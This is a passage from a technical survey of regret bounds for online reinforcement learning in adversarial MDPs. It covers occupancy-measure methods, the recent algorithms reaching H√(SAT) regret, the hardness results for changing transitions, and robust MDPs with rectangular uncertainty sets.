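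Mirror descent then needs an occupancy measure that includes the next state. Let $q(s,a,s')$ be the probability of visiting $(s,a)$ and then moving to $s'$. If the entries of each layer sum to 1 and the flow into every state equals the flow out, $q$ determines both a policy and a kernel. Dividing $q(s,a,s')$ by $\sum_{y}q(s,a,y)$ gives the kernel. The learner can therefore choose the kernel along with the policy. Let $\Delta(\mathcal P)$ contain the occupancy measures of all policies under all kernels in $\mathcal P$. Its constraints are still linear in $q$, so the learner can use the O-REPS update with $\Delta(\mathcal P)$ in place of $\Delta$. The result, $\hat q_{t+1}$, determines the policy for the next episode.

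The minimization uses the set optimistically, favoring kernels that make low-loss state-action pairs easy to reach, whereas a robust MDP evaluates a policy under the kernel that is worst for the learner. Optimism works here because the set shrinks. If the favorable kernel is roughly right, the policy does well. If the kernel is wrong, the policy leads the learner to the pairs where the kernel's predictions fail, and the new data eventually exclude it from the set.

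The last step is to estimate the losses. The learner cannot calculate $q_t(s,a)$, its true probability of visiting a pair under $\pi_t$, so it divides each observed loss by the largest value that any plausible kernel gives:

$$u_t(s,a)=\max_{\hat P\in\mathcal P}q^{\hat P,\pi_t}(s,a),\qquad \hat\ell_t(s,a)=\frac{\ell_t(s,a)}{u_t(s,a)+\gamma}\ \text{ if the learner visited }(s,a),\text{ and 0 otherwise.}$$

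Here $u_t$ is the upper occupancy bound, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that keeps the estimates from getting too large. Suppose a pair has loss 0.6, a true visit probability of 0.1 and an upper bound of 0.125. Ignoring $\gamma$, the estimate is 4.8 when the pair is visited and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.48, which is below the true loss. The estimates are too low on average, especially at pairs whose visit probabilities are uncertain, and this encourages the learner to explore those pairs. Jin and colleagues contrast this with an earlier algorithm that divided by $\hat q_t$, whose estimates could be too high or too low and whose regret bound was of order $T^{3/4}$.

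The learner can compute $u_t(s,a)$ by working backwards from $s$ one layer at a time, even though the maximum ranges over whole kernels. This works because the confidence set is rectangular, meaning it constrains each state-action pair separately. At each earlier pair, the learner shifts as much probability as the set allows toward the next states from which $s$ is most likely to be reached.

### The two terms that cost a factor of √S

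Let $q^*$ be the occupancy measure of the best policy in hindsight. Jin and colleagues split the regret into four sums:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\underbrace{\sum_t\langle q_t-\hat q_t,\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{occupancy error}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\hat q_t,\ell_t-\hat\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{learner bias}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle\hat q_t-q^*,\hat\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{mirror-descent regret}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\langle q^*,\hat\ell_t-\ell_t\rangle}_{\text{comparator bias}}.$$

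The mirror-descent regret is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithmic factors, as in O-REPS. The comparator bias is at most zero on average, because the estimates are too low. The other two sums are larger.

Zhang shows where the occupancy error comes from. Let $\hat P_t$ be the kernel that belongs to $\hat q_t$, and let $V_t$ be the value function of $\pi_t$ under the true kernel. Then

$$\langle q_t-\hat q_t,\ell_t\rangle=\sum_{s,a}\hat q_t(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)\big]V_t(s').$$

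The values are at most H. After n visits to a state-action pair in layer h, the errors in its transition probabilities to the $S_{h+1}$ states of the next layer add up to order $\sqrt{S_{h+1}/n}$. Summing $1/\sqrt n$ over all visits to a pair gives about twice the square root of the number of visits, and the $S_hA$ pairs in layer h receive T visits in total. The layer therefore contributes about $H\sqrt{S_{h+1}}\cdot\sqrt{S_hAT}$, and the sum over layers is at most of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$.

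The learner bias has the same size. On average, $\hat\ell_t$ underestimates $\ell_t$ by the fraction $1-q_t/u_t$, so the bias is at most the sum of $u_t-q_t$ over all pairs and episodes. A similar count bounds this sum because $u_t$ is a visit probability under some kernel in the set. This step requires the separate limit that Jin and colleagues place on the error for each next state. Rosenberg and Mansour limited only the total error at each pair, and with that looser set the proof would give $HS^2\sqrt{AT}$.

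The best known lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$. It applies even under full information because, as Zhang notes, its hard cases share one fixed loss function and differ only in their transitions. As a rough sketch, suppose each episode contains one important decision, with about $SA$ options, and the resulting transition determines whether every later step has loss 0 or 1. The learner then faces a bandit problem with about $SA$ options and losses up to $H$. Seeing the whole loss function does not help, because the learner still has to try the options to find out where they lead.

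The factor of $\sqrt S$ arises because the proof bounds the effect of errors in the estimated kernel for the worst possible value function. For a value function fixed in advance, the error of the empirical average after $n$ visits is only about $H/\sqrt n$, however many next states there are. When the losses never change, algorithms can apply this bound to the optimal value function and reach a regret of $H\sqrt{SAT}$. Schlisselberg and colleagues explain that this approach fails under adversarial losses because it requires a close link between the learner's policy in each episode and the optimal policy, while online learning only compares their total losses over all episodes.

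### The first improvements

*Narrowing the Gap between Adversarial and Stochastic MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Tiapkin, Chzhen and Stoltz, 2024) was the first paper to remove the factor, though only under full information. Its algorithm runs an experts-style method at every state, using action values from the empirical kernel plus an exploration bonus. It keeps the kernel estimate and the bonus fixed within an epoch. The proof uses an analysis from the fixed-loss setting, which groups episodes by a short record of the data behind their kernel estimates. This grouping controls the errors for all the changing value functions together.

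Their regret is of order $H^3\sqrt{SAT}$ in the notation used here. This improves on $HS\sqrt{AT}$ only if $S$ is larger than $H^4$. One factor of $H$ comes from leaving the estimated values unclipped. Algorithms for fixed losses usually clip them at $H$, but the performance-difference identity does not hold for clipped values.

Schlisselberg and colleagues lowered the rate to $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, again under full information. They reduce the problem to one with known transitions. The reduction requires a known-transition algorithm that chooses its policy in each layer using only information from later layers. Their own local algorithm meets this condition, but its regret of $\sqrt{H^3T}$ is a factor of $\sqrt H$ too high, and this factor carries over to the final bound. An algorithm of the same type with regret $H\sqrt T$ would give the optimal rate.

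Bandit feedback adds the learner bias, which a better analysis of the value function does not remove. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, avoid it by estimating the inverse visit probability directly. If the learner kept playing $\pi_t$, the number of further episodes until its next visit to (s,a) would average $1/q_t(s,a)$. Keeping the policy fixed for so long would slow learning, and earlier episodes are unsuitable because the learner used them to compute $\pi_t$. So Kulkarni and colleagues let the policy change and filter the later episodes. The learner accepts each trajectory with a probability proportional to

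$$\prod_h\frac{\pi_t(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_k(a_h\mid s_h)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy of the later episode. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so the learner can calculate this ratio without knowing P. The accepted trajectories have the same distribution as fresh ones from $\pi_t$. The loss estimate is ready only after a delay, and Kulkarni and colleagues treat this like delayed feedback from the environment. For pairs that the policy visits too rarely, the algorithm makes no estimate and relies on an exploration bonus.

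The bound's leading term is $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAT}$. It has the right dependence on $S$, but is smaller than the leading term for UOB-REPS only if $S$ exceeds $H^3$.

*Improved Regret in Adversarial MDPs via Model-Free Self-Normalized Policy Optimization* (Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the idea and obtains a regret bound of $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAT}$. Each state has its own blocks of episodes, during which only the action probabilities at that state stay fixed, and rarely visited states have longer blocks. If the learner visits a state N times in a block of L episodes, the fraction N/L replaces the unknown visit probability. The method needs no estimate of the transition kernel.

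### Temporal-difference corrections and gradual delivery

Two papers from November 2026 achieve $H\sqrt{SAT}$ regret up to logarithmic factors under bandit feedback. Both return to occupancy measures and change the losses the optimizer receives.

Li and Tsuchiya, in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, estimate the occupancy error from data instead of bounding it by the size of a confidence set. Let $\hat V_t$ be the value function under the estimated kernel $\hat P_t$. When the learner visits (s,a) and moves to $s'$, the temporal-difference error is

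$$\hat V_t(s')-\sum_{y}\hat P_t(y\mid s,a)\,\hat V_t(y),$$

the value of the state it reached minus the value the model predicted. Suppose the model gives the highway a jam probability of 0.2, but the true probability is 0.3. With values of 1 for jammed and 0 for clear, the error is 0.8 after a jam and −0.2 otherwise. Its average is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.1, exactly the amount by which the model underestimates the expected loss.

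Summed along a trajectory, these errors give an unbiased estimate of the occupancy error. Li and Tsuchiya add them to the losses so that the correction averages zero for any policy evaluated under the true kernel. The correction therefore doesn't raise the benchmark's expected loss, but the learner's computed loss now includes its modeling error, so the optimizer's regret bound covers that error too. As a result, the kernel estimates need only a fixed relative accuracy. The learner estimates each transition probability once, after seeing that transition a set number of times, and never updates it.

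Gradual delivery takes care of the learner bias. When the learner observes a loss $\ell$ at (s,a) in episode t, it stores the loss with a weight of 1. In each later episode it passes $1/C$ of the weighted loss to the optimizer, where C is a constant, and multiplies the weight by $1-\tilde q/C$. Here $\tilde q$ is an estimate of $q_t(s,a)$ from that later episode. It is zero if the episode misses (s,a), and otherwise it is the product of the ratios $\pi_t(a\mid s)/\pi_k(a\mid s)$ for the actions up to and including that visit. Its average is exactly the true visit probability. Writing q for that probability, the expected total over infinitely many episodes is

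$$\frac{\ell}{C}\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\Big(1-\frac{q}{C}\Big)^m=\frac{\ell}{q}.$$

This is the importance-weighted loss that O-REPS computes from P. For example, with $\ell=0.6$, q = 0.1 and C = 10, the optimizer receives 0.06 in the next episode, and the weight then falls by 1% per episode on average. The total is 0.06/0.01 = 6, the same as if the learner knew q. If the policy changes so much that the ratios could become large, the learner instead uses an upper estimate of q from its kernel estimate. Such changes are too rare to affect the rate.

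### Bias injection over blocks

Zhang's algorithm, B²OMD, keeps the confidence set and the upper occupancy bound of UOB-REPS but makes their errors much smaller. It adds a bias to the loss that doesn't change which policy is best. For any function $\varphi$ on states that is zero at the end of the episode, and for every policy $\pi$,

$$\sum_{s,a}q^{\pi}(s,a)\Big[\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\varphi(s')-\varphi(s)\Big]=-\varphi(s_0).$$

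Each step adds the value of $\varphi$ at the next state and subtracts its value at the current one, so all the terms cancel except the starting value. Adding the bracketed term to the loss therefore changes the total loss of every policy by the same amount.

Under a wrong kernel the terms do not cancel, and Zhang uses this to correct the occupancy error. If $\varphi$ is an estimate $\hat V$ of the current policy's value function, the occupancy error becomes

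$$\sum_{s,a}\hat q(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

The error in estimating V has replaced V itself, which could be as large as H. Both brackets shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt n$, so their product shrinks like $1/n$. Over 10,000 visits, $1/\sqrt n$ sums to about 198 and $1/n$ to about 10. The total error now grows only with powers of $\log T$.

The learner bias shrinks in the same way. B²OMD multiplies the usual estimate by a factor of about $2-\tilde q/u$, where $\tilde q$ is the observed frequency of visits to the state. In the earlier example, with a loss of 0.6, q = 0.1 and u = 0.125, this factor averages about 1.2 and raises the average estimate from 0.48 to about 0.576. The shortfall from the true loss drops from 20% to about 4%, which is the square of 20%.

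The learner needs several episodes with the same policy to estimate the value function, so B²OMD updates its policy only once per block of 2m episodes, where m is S/H rounded up. One half of the block, chosen at random, supplies the losses for the value estimate, and the other half supplies the next states to which the learner applies that estimate. If the losses and next states came from the same trajectories, their errors would be correlated. The bias also contains the unknown P, so the algorithm predicts the next state's value from the lower ends of the confidence intervals and corrects the prediction with the observed next states.

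Neither method removes the extra regret from learning the transitions. The corrections make the losses noisier, which raises the optimizer's own regret from $\sqrt{HSAT}$ to $H\sqrt{SAT}$. Both papers control the noise by adding a logarithmic barrier, which penalizes very small occupancies, to the entropy term. The optimal rate is higher than with known transitions by a factor of $\sqrt H$ under bandit feedback and about $\sqrt{SA}$ under full information.

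### What the bounds give for a million episodes

With H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and T = 1,000,000, no learner can have a regret above HT, or 10 million, because an episode's loss is at most 10. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Bandit-feedback result | Leading term | Value | Additive term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | $HS\sqrt{AT}$ | 2,000,000 | none stated | – |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | $H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAT}$ | 6,300,000 | $H^4S^2A$ | $4\times10^8$ |
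| Levy and colleagues | $H^{7/4}\sqrt{SAT}$ | 1,100,000 | none | – |
| Li and Tsuchiya | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 200,000 | $H^2S^3A^2\max\{SA,H^2\}$ | $6.4\times10^{11}$ |
| Zhang | $H\sqrt{SAT}$ | 200,000 | $S^5A$ | $4\times10^{10}$ |

The leading terms in the new algorithms' bounds are ten times smaller than the one for UOB-REPS. But the additive term in Li and Tsuchiya's bound is 64,000 times the trivial bound HT, which is 10 million here. Their bound drops below HT only after about 64 billion episodes, and its leading term exceeds the additive term only after about $10^{19}$ episodes. Zhang's additive term is smaller but still 4,000 times the trivial bound. Zhang's guarantee also covers only the expected regret, whereas Li and Tsuchiya's holds with high probability.

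The older analysis may also have an additive term. *Cooperative Online Learning in Stochastic and Adversarial MDPs* (2022) extends UOB-REPS to several learners that share their data, and its bound includes a term of order $S^3A$, which is 4 million here. With $\delta=0.01$, logarithms raise the leading term for UOB-REPS to about 9.9 million, Levy and colleagues' bound to about 110 million and Li and Tsuchiya's leading term to about 120 million. With logarithms and constants included, none of these bounds is a useful guarantee at this scale.

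Li and Tsuchiya's bound is weak partly because of their algorithm, though a pessimistic analysis can also make a bound weak. With their parameter settings, the learner must observe a transition about $10^{13}$ times before using it, and it ignores everything in a trajectory after the first transition that has not reached this count. No transition reaches this count in a million episodes, so the learner would learn only from the losses at the starting state. Smaller constants might work in practice, but the proof does not cover them.

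"Optimal" here therefore describes how regret grows as T increases without limit while S, A and H stay fixed. For large enough T, some algorithm keeps its regret within logarithmic factors of $H\sqrt{SAT}$ on every MDP and every loss sequence fixed in advance, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. This result doesn't determine which algorithm to use for a million episodes.

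## Why hindsight regret fails when transitions also change

The algorithms so far rely on a fixed transition kernel. Suppose instead that nature picks a new kernel $P_t$ as well as new losses for every episode. Hindsight regret is defined as before, but a policy's value in each episode now depends on both that episode's kernel and its losses.

The earlier proofs for MDP-E and O-REPS fail when transitions change between episodes. The MDP-E proof weights the regret at each state by the benchmark's visit probability $q^\pi(s)$, which is the same in every episode when the transitions are fixed. When $q^\pi(s)$ changes with $P_t$, low regret at every state no longer implies low regret overall. O-REPS chooses a point in the polytope $\Delta$, which now also changes from episode to episode.

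Estimating the average kernel does not help. Suppose a policy must make two transitions in a row to reach its goal, and both succeed in odd episodes and fail in even ones. The policy reaches its goal half the time. Under the average kernel, each transition succeeds with probability 0.5, so the policy would appear to reach its goal only a quarter of the time.

The best fixed policy may also need memory. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two kernels alternate over five episodes. A state in the middle of each episode reveals which kernel is active. The last decision state looks the same under both kernels, but the right action there depends on the kernel. The best policy that uses only the current state has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy that remembers the middle state has no loss.

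Two separate obstacles stand in the way of low hindsight regret. One is computing time, and the other is a lack of information.

### The computational obstacle: parity with noise

Suppose the learner sees all of $P_t$ and $\ell_t$ after each episode. It can then calculate what every policy would have lost and run exponential weights over the $A^S$ deterministic policies. The regret is of order $H\sqrt{TS\log A}$ even when the transitions change, because the algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of losses. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, prove that this rate is optimal up to a constant factor. The learner therefore has enough information to achieve low regret, but this algorithm has to keep $A^S$ weights.

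With fixed transitions, local updates and occupancy measures avoid this computation. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues showed in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) that a similarly efficient method for changing transitions would solve a problem that cryptographers rely on being hard. In each round, a learner sees a string of n bits, predicts a label of 0 or 1, and then sees the true label. A parity function picks some of the n positions and predicts 1 if an odd number of the bits there are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to do nearly as well as the best parity function, which may itself often be wrong. The fastest algorithm the paper cites for learning noisy parities takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$.

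Each round becomes an episode of an MDP with two columns of states, a and b, and one layer for each bit. The learner starts in column a. It can always stay in its column, but it can cross to the other one at layer i only if bit i is 1. The last step has loss $y$ from column a and $1-y$ from column b, and all other steps have zero loss. Ending in column a therefore means predicting 0, and ending in column b means predicting 1.

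Every parity function corresponds to a fixed policy that tries to cross at exactly the positions the function picks. For example, on the string (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), the policy for the function that picks the first three positions crosses at the first bit, cannot cross at the second, and crosses back at the third. It ends in column a and so predicts 0, which is correct because two of the three bits are 1. The policy's loss equals the parity function's error in every round. An efficient algorithm whose regret on these MDPs is sublinear and grows only polynomially in n would therefore learn noisy parities efficiently.

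The learner in this reduction sees the transitions before it acts, so knowing them in advance does not remove the difficulty. The difficulty does depend on nature controlling both the transitions and the losses. If each edge's loss comes from a fixed distribution, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm with regret of order $m^3\sqrt T$ on a graph with m nodes.

A later paper, *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022), assumes instead that randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP efficiently. Under this assumption, it shows that when an opponent's actions affect the transitions, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret that is also polynomial in S, A and H. This holds even if the learner knows the game, the opponent chooses at random from a small known set of policies, and the learner finds out after each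 episode which one the opponent used.

### The statistical obstacle: a combination lock

Now suppose the learner sees only its own path. Tian and colleagues proved that its regret is then at least of order

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^H T},\;T\big\}$$

in the worst case, however much computing power it has. Their proof uses an MDP that works like a combination lock. The version below uses rewards and includes a simplification by Schlisselberg and colleagues.

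Each episode begins in $s_0$, and every later layer has two states, 0 and 1. The two actions are also called 0 and 1. Before the first episode, nature draws a secret string $X=(x_1,\dots,x_H)$ by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Before every episode, it draws a fresh string $Y=(y_1,\dots,y_{H-1})$ in the same way. The bit $x_h$ is the correct $h$-th action in every episode. The bit $y_h$ determines which state in layer $h$ is good in that episode, and the other state is bad.

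- From $s_0$ or a good state, the correct action leads to the good state in the next layer, and the wrong action leads to the bad one.
- From a bad state, both actions lead to the bad state in the next layer.
- Only the last action can earn a reward. The reward is 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ if the learner is in a good state and takes the correct action, and with probability $\tfrac12$ otherwise.

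The learner gets the better odds only if its whole sequence of actions equals X.

The learner's observations before the reward give no information about X. If the learner has made no mistake so far, its next state is $y_h$, and otherwise it is $1-y_h$. Since $y_h$ is a fresh fair coin flip, the next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both cases, as if the learner's progress were encrypted with a one-time pad. For example, if the first correct action is 1, then action 1 leads to state 0 and action 0 leads to state 1 when $y_1=0$, and the reverse holds when $y_1=1$. A learner that doesn't know $y_1$ cannot tell from the next state whether its first action was a mistake.

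Only the final reward is informative, and its distribution depends only on whether the action sequence equals X. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with $2^H$ arms, one for each action sequence, and one arm is slightly better than the rest. A sequence with one wrong action has the same reward distribution as any other wrong sequence, so the learner cannot find the correct actions one at a time.

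To detect an advantage of $\varepsilon$, a learner must try a sequence about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, so testing all $2^H$ sequences takes about $2^H/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. If nature sets $\varepsilon$ to about $\sqrt{2^H/T}$, the search takes about $T$ episodes, and the learner plays wrong sequences for much of the run. It loses $\varepsilon$ in each of those episodes, so its total regret is of order $\varepsilon T=\sqrt{2^HT}$. If $T$ is smaller than $2^H$, nature can keep $\varepsilon$ constant, and the regret grows in proportion to $T$. The benchmark is the policy that always plays X, which is the same in every episode and needs no memory.

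With H = 20, the lock has only 39 states and 2 actions but 1,048,576 possible combinations, so trying each one once takes more than a million episodes. Leaving out constants, reaching an average regret of 0.01 per episode takes about 10 billion episodes. With H = 40, it takes about $10^{16}$. If the transitions are unknown but fixed, the optimal rate, $H\sqrt{SAT}$, gives about 2.5 billion episodes for an MDP the same size as the 40-step lock.

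### How feedback and memory change the rate

The lock works because the learner never sees the kernel. The table below gives the rates that Schlisselberg and colleagues prove for different kinds of feedback after each episode. The benchmark is the best policy that uses only the current state. The table omits logarithmic factors, and the last two rows also omit powers of H.

| What the learner sees | Regret |
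|---|---|
| All losses and the whole kernel | $H\sqrt{ST}$ |
| Losses on its path and the whole kernel | between $H\sqrt{SAT}$ and $S\sqrt{HAT}$ |
| All losses, but transitions only on its path | at least $\sqrt{A^{H-1}ST}$ |
| Losses and transitions only on its path | $\sqrt{A^HST}$ |

Seeing all the losses barely helps in the lock. It reveals at most which state was good in the last layer, so the learner finds out whether it made a mistake but not where.

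The regret rate rises further when the benchmark includes policies with memory. Wang and colleagues prove that, with n states in each layer, the optimal regret is of order $\sqrt{(nA)^HT}$ up to logarithms. Their algorithm uses ratios of action probabilities to estimate how likely a policy is to produce each whole trajectory. It can do this without knowing the transition probabilities because they cancel. Its regret is sublinear, but for n = A = 2 and H = 20 the bound is useful only after about $10^{12}$ episodes.

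A policy with memory can also fit pure noise. Liu and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent plays random bits and the learner earns a reward only by matching the last bit. Suppose the opponent draws a fresh string of 20 bits in each of 1,000 episodes. The first 19 bits almost never repeat, so a policy chosen in hindsight can use them to look up the twentieth and earn nearly 1,000. Every learner earns 500 on average, because it can't predict the last bit when it acts. The regret of about 500 arises because the hindsight policy was fitted to the random bits after they were drawn.

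### Exceptions and what they require

**Mixing and a small policy class.** Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues study a single long run in which the kernel and the loss function change at every step. They assume that every kernel mixes under every policy, with the same mixing time $\tau$, and that the learner sees both functions after each step. Their algorithm runs exponential weights over a finite class $\Pi$ of policies but rarely switches. It keeps its current policy with a probability equal to the ratio of that policy's new weight to its old one, and otherwise draws a policy at random according to the weights. The expected regret is at most

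$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log|\Pi|}+\log|\Pi| .$$

The 4 comes from exponential weights, and the $2\tau^2$ comes from the time the state distribution takes to adjust after a switch. With 1,000 policies and a million steps, the algorithm switches at most about 2,600 times on average. If no loss exceeds 1, the bound is about 0.06 per step for $\tau=3$ and 0.54 for $\tau=10$.

The algorithm has to calculate every policy's expected loss at each step, so it is efficient only if $\Pi$ is small enough to list. If $\Pi$ contains all deterministic policies, $\log|\Pi|$ is only $S\log A$, but the computation is again exponential in S. The mixing assumption also excludes deterministic transitions.

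If the transitions are deterministic and nature uses only G different transition graphs, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues have an efficient algorithm whose regret grows like $G\sqrt T$. This is sublinear as long as G grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The result does not apply to the parity reduction, which may use a new graph in nearly every episode.

Schlisselberg and colleagues let the transitions change arbitrarily at a small number k of known steps in the episode, while the others stay fixed. They split the probability that a policy visits a state-action pair into two factors. The first is the chance of reaching the pair given the outcomes at the k steps, which depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions. The second is the chance that the adversarial transitions produce those outcomes, which changes between episodes but does not depend on the policy. The learner optimizes the first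 factor and treats the second as part of the loss.

If the k steps are consecutive and the benchmark has no memory, the exponential factor in the bound falls from $A^{H/2}$ to $A^{(k+1)/2}$. For A = 2, H = 20 and k = 2, it falls from 1,024 to about 2.8. A learner that doesn't know which steps are adversarial has an additional regret term of order $T^{2/3}$.

**Small total change.** Other bounds allow every transition to change but add a term for the total amount of change. One measure is the distance of the kernels from a single fixed kernel P, added over layers and episodes:

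$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\max_{(s,a)\text{ in layer }h}\big\lVert P_t(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The best bound of this type that Wang and colleagues list in 2026 is of order $\sqrt{SAT}+C$, ignoring logarithms and powers of H. An episode's loss is at most H, so replacing P by $P_t$ changes a policy's expected loss by at most H/2 times that episode's contribution to C. Over the whole run, the learner's and the benchmark's losses together change by at most HC, which explains the term proportional to C. A full proof must also deal with the learner's data, which come from the changed kernels.

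Suppose the highway's jam probability is 0.9 on 10,000 of a million trips and 0.2 on the rest. Each bad day adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to C, so the total is 14,000, or 0.014 per trip. If the probability instead alternates between 0.1 and 0.6, C is at least 500,000 for any choice of P. The extra term is 0.5 per trip, more than the side road's entire loss of 0.4, so the bound is useless. But a problem can be easy even when C is large. Here the driver has only one real decision and could treat the two roads as the arms of a bandit, with regret of order $\sqrt T$ however the jams vary. The bound is most useful when episodes are long and the kernel rarely changes by much.

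### Competing with the worst-case value instead

If none of these exceptions applies, the learner can aim for the worst-case value $v^*$. It can achieve sublinear regret against $v^*$ even if it sees only its own path.

This goal is never harder to achieve than low hindsight regret. The best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much as a policy $\pi^*$ that guarantees $v^*$, so any upper bound on hindsight regret is also an upper bound on worst-case-value regret, provided the benchmark class includes $\pi^*$. Liu and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum Markov games some policy that uses only the current state attains the worst-case value, so the benchmark class only needs to include policies of that kind.

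Matching pennies is a simple counterexample to the converse. The learner and nature each choose heads or tails, and the learner earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. As an MDP, heads leads to a winning state with probability $\theta$ and tails leads there with probability $1-\theta$, where nature chooses $\theta$. A learner that plays heads with probability $p$ earns $p\theta+(1-p)(1-\theta)$ on average. Nature can reduce this to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the worst-case value is 0.5.

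Now suppose nature plays heads 70% of the time in every episode. A learner that flips a fair coin earns 0.5 per episode on average and has no worst-case-value regret, but the best fixed reply, always playing heads, would earn 0.7. The learner's hindsight regret therefore grows by an average of 0.2 per episode and reaches 200 after 1,000 episodes. Worst-case-value regret can also be negative, and for a learner that always plays heads it averages −200 over the same 1,000 episodes.

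Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock in the first half of the games and paper in the second half. Choosing uniformly at random earns an average score of zero against any opponent, including this one. Always playing paper wins every game in the first half and ties every game in the second.

The combination lock shows how much easier the new goal can be. If nature can choose any secret string, no policy can guarantee more than a $2^{-H}$ chance of playing it. The worst-case value is therefore $\tfrac12+\varepsilon 2^{-H}$, and a learner can reach it from the first episode by choosing every action at random. This learner has no regret by the new standard, even though it never tries to find the combination. The exponential lower bound disappears because the new benchmark can be reached without knowing the combination.

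With the new benchmark, the learner therefore no longer has to exploit regularities in nature's behavior, but the guarantee now depends on the set of environments. If the set includes an environment in which every action earns zero reward, $v^*$ is zero and every learner meets the benchmark. Hindsight regret avoids this problem because its benchmark depends on the kernels and rewards that actually occurred.

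The worst-case value is a better standard than hindsight regret when nature reacts to the learner's past behavior. Hindsight regret can then mislead, as in the example from Arora and colleagues, but the guarantee of $v^*$ still holds provided every kernel nature uses belongs to the set.

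## Robust Markov decision processes with rectangular uncertainty sets

A robust MDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but the planner knows only that the transition kernel lies in an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$. The planner knows the set itself and must commit to a policy in advance, so finding the best policy is a matter of computation, not of learning. With rewards and a discount factor $\gamma$, the goal is the policy that attains the worst-case value

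$$v^*=\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E^{\pi}_{P}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\gamma^n\,r(s_n,a_n)\Big].$$

Solving this directly would mean searching through all policies and, for each one, through all kernels. In an ordinary MDP the Bellman equation avoids the search by optimizing one state at a time. Nature's minimization splits up in the same way if the uncertainty set is state-action rectangular, meaning that it is a product

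$$\mathcal P=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P(s,a),$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that nature may use for the next state after action a in state s. Any combination of allowed distributions then makes an allowed kernel. Suilen and colleagues give an example of a set without this property. One action leads to a certain state with a probability x between 0.1 and 0.4, and another action leads to the same state with probability exactly 2x, so nature's choice for one action fixes its choice for the other. If each probability had its own interval, the set would be rectangular.

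### Origins

The max-min formulation goes back to *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973), which treats the problem as a game and solves it by policy iteration, alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it. *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (White and Eldeib, 1994) describes each next-state distribution by a list of linear inequalities, which can express statistical confidence limits or verbal statements about what is likely. *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 2000) uses a simpler description, with an upper and a lower bound on each transition probability and reward. Its version of value iteration needs a polynomial number of rounds for a fixed discount factor. When a planner merges several states into one, the intervals can also cover the different transition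 probabilities of the merged states.

Iyengar pointed out that Satia and Lave, like White and Eldeib, never discussed why it matters whether nature's choices are independent. He took rectangularity from the economists Epstein and Schneider, who used it in a theory of decisions with multiple priors. He also noted that Satia and Lave's 1973 paper did not show that its procedure for evaluating a policy converges. The procedure alternates between computing the policy's value under a fixed kernel and replacing that kernel with the worst one for the computed value.

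Nilim and El Ghaoui arrived at the same recursion independently. Iyengar objected that their first report, a 2002 report on aircraft routing, did not prove that the recursion gives the worst-case value. They proved this in a longer report in 2004. Both works appeared in journals the next year, as Iyengar (2005) and as Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005).

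Both were responding to errors in estimated probabilities. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) connects this problem to the "optimizer's curse". A planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, so on average the policy performs worse than expected. In a sequential problem, the same mistaken estimate does damage at every step.

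### The step that needs rectangularity

The derivation is easiest in a layered MDP with H steps and no discounting. Fix a policy $\pi$, let $V_P(s)$ be its expected reward from state s under kernel P, and let $W(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_P(s)$. Split the kernel into p, the distributions that apply at s, and $P'$, those that apply in later layers. Then

$$W(s)=\min_{(p,P')}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{P'}(s')\Big].$$

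To get a recursion, the minimum over $P'$ has to move inside the sum over next states. For any uncertainty set and any nonnegative weights $w(s')$,

$$\min_{P'}\sum_{s'}w(s')\,V_{P'}(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}w(s')\,\min_{P'}V_{P'}(s').$$

Nature must use one later kernel for all the next states on the left, but may use a different one for each on the right.

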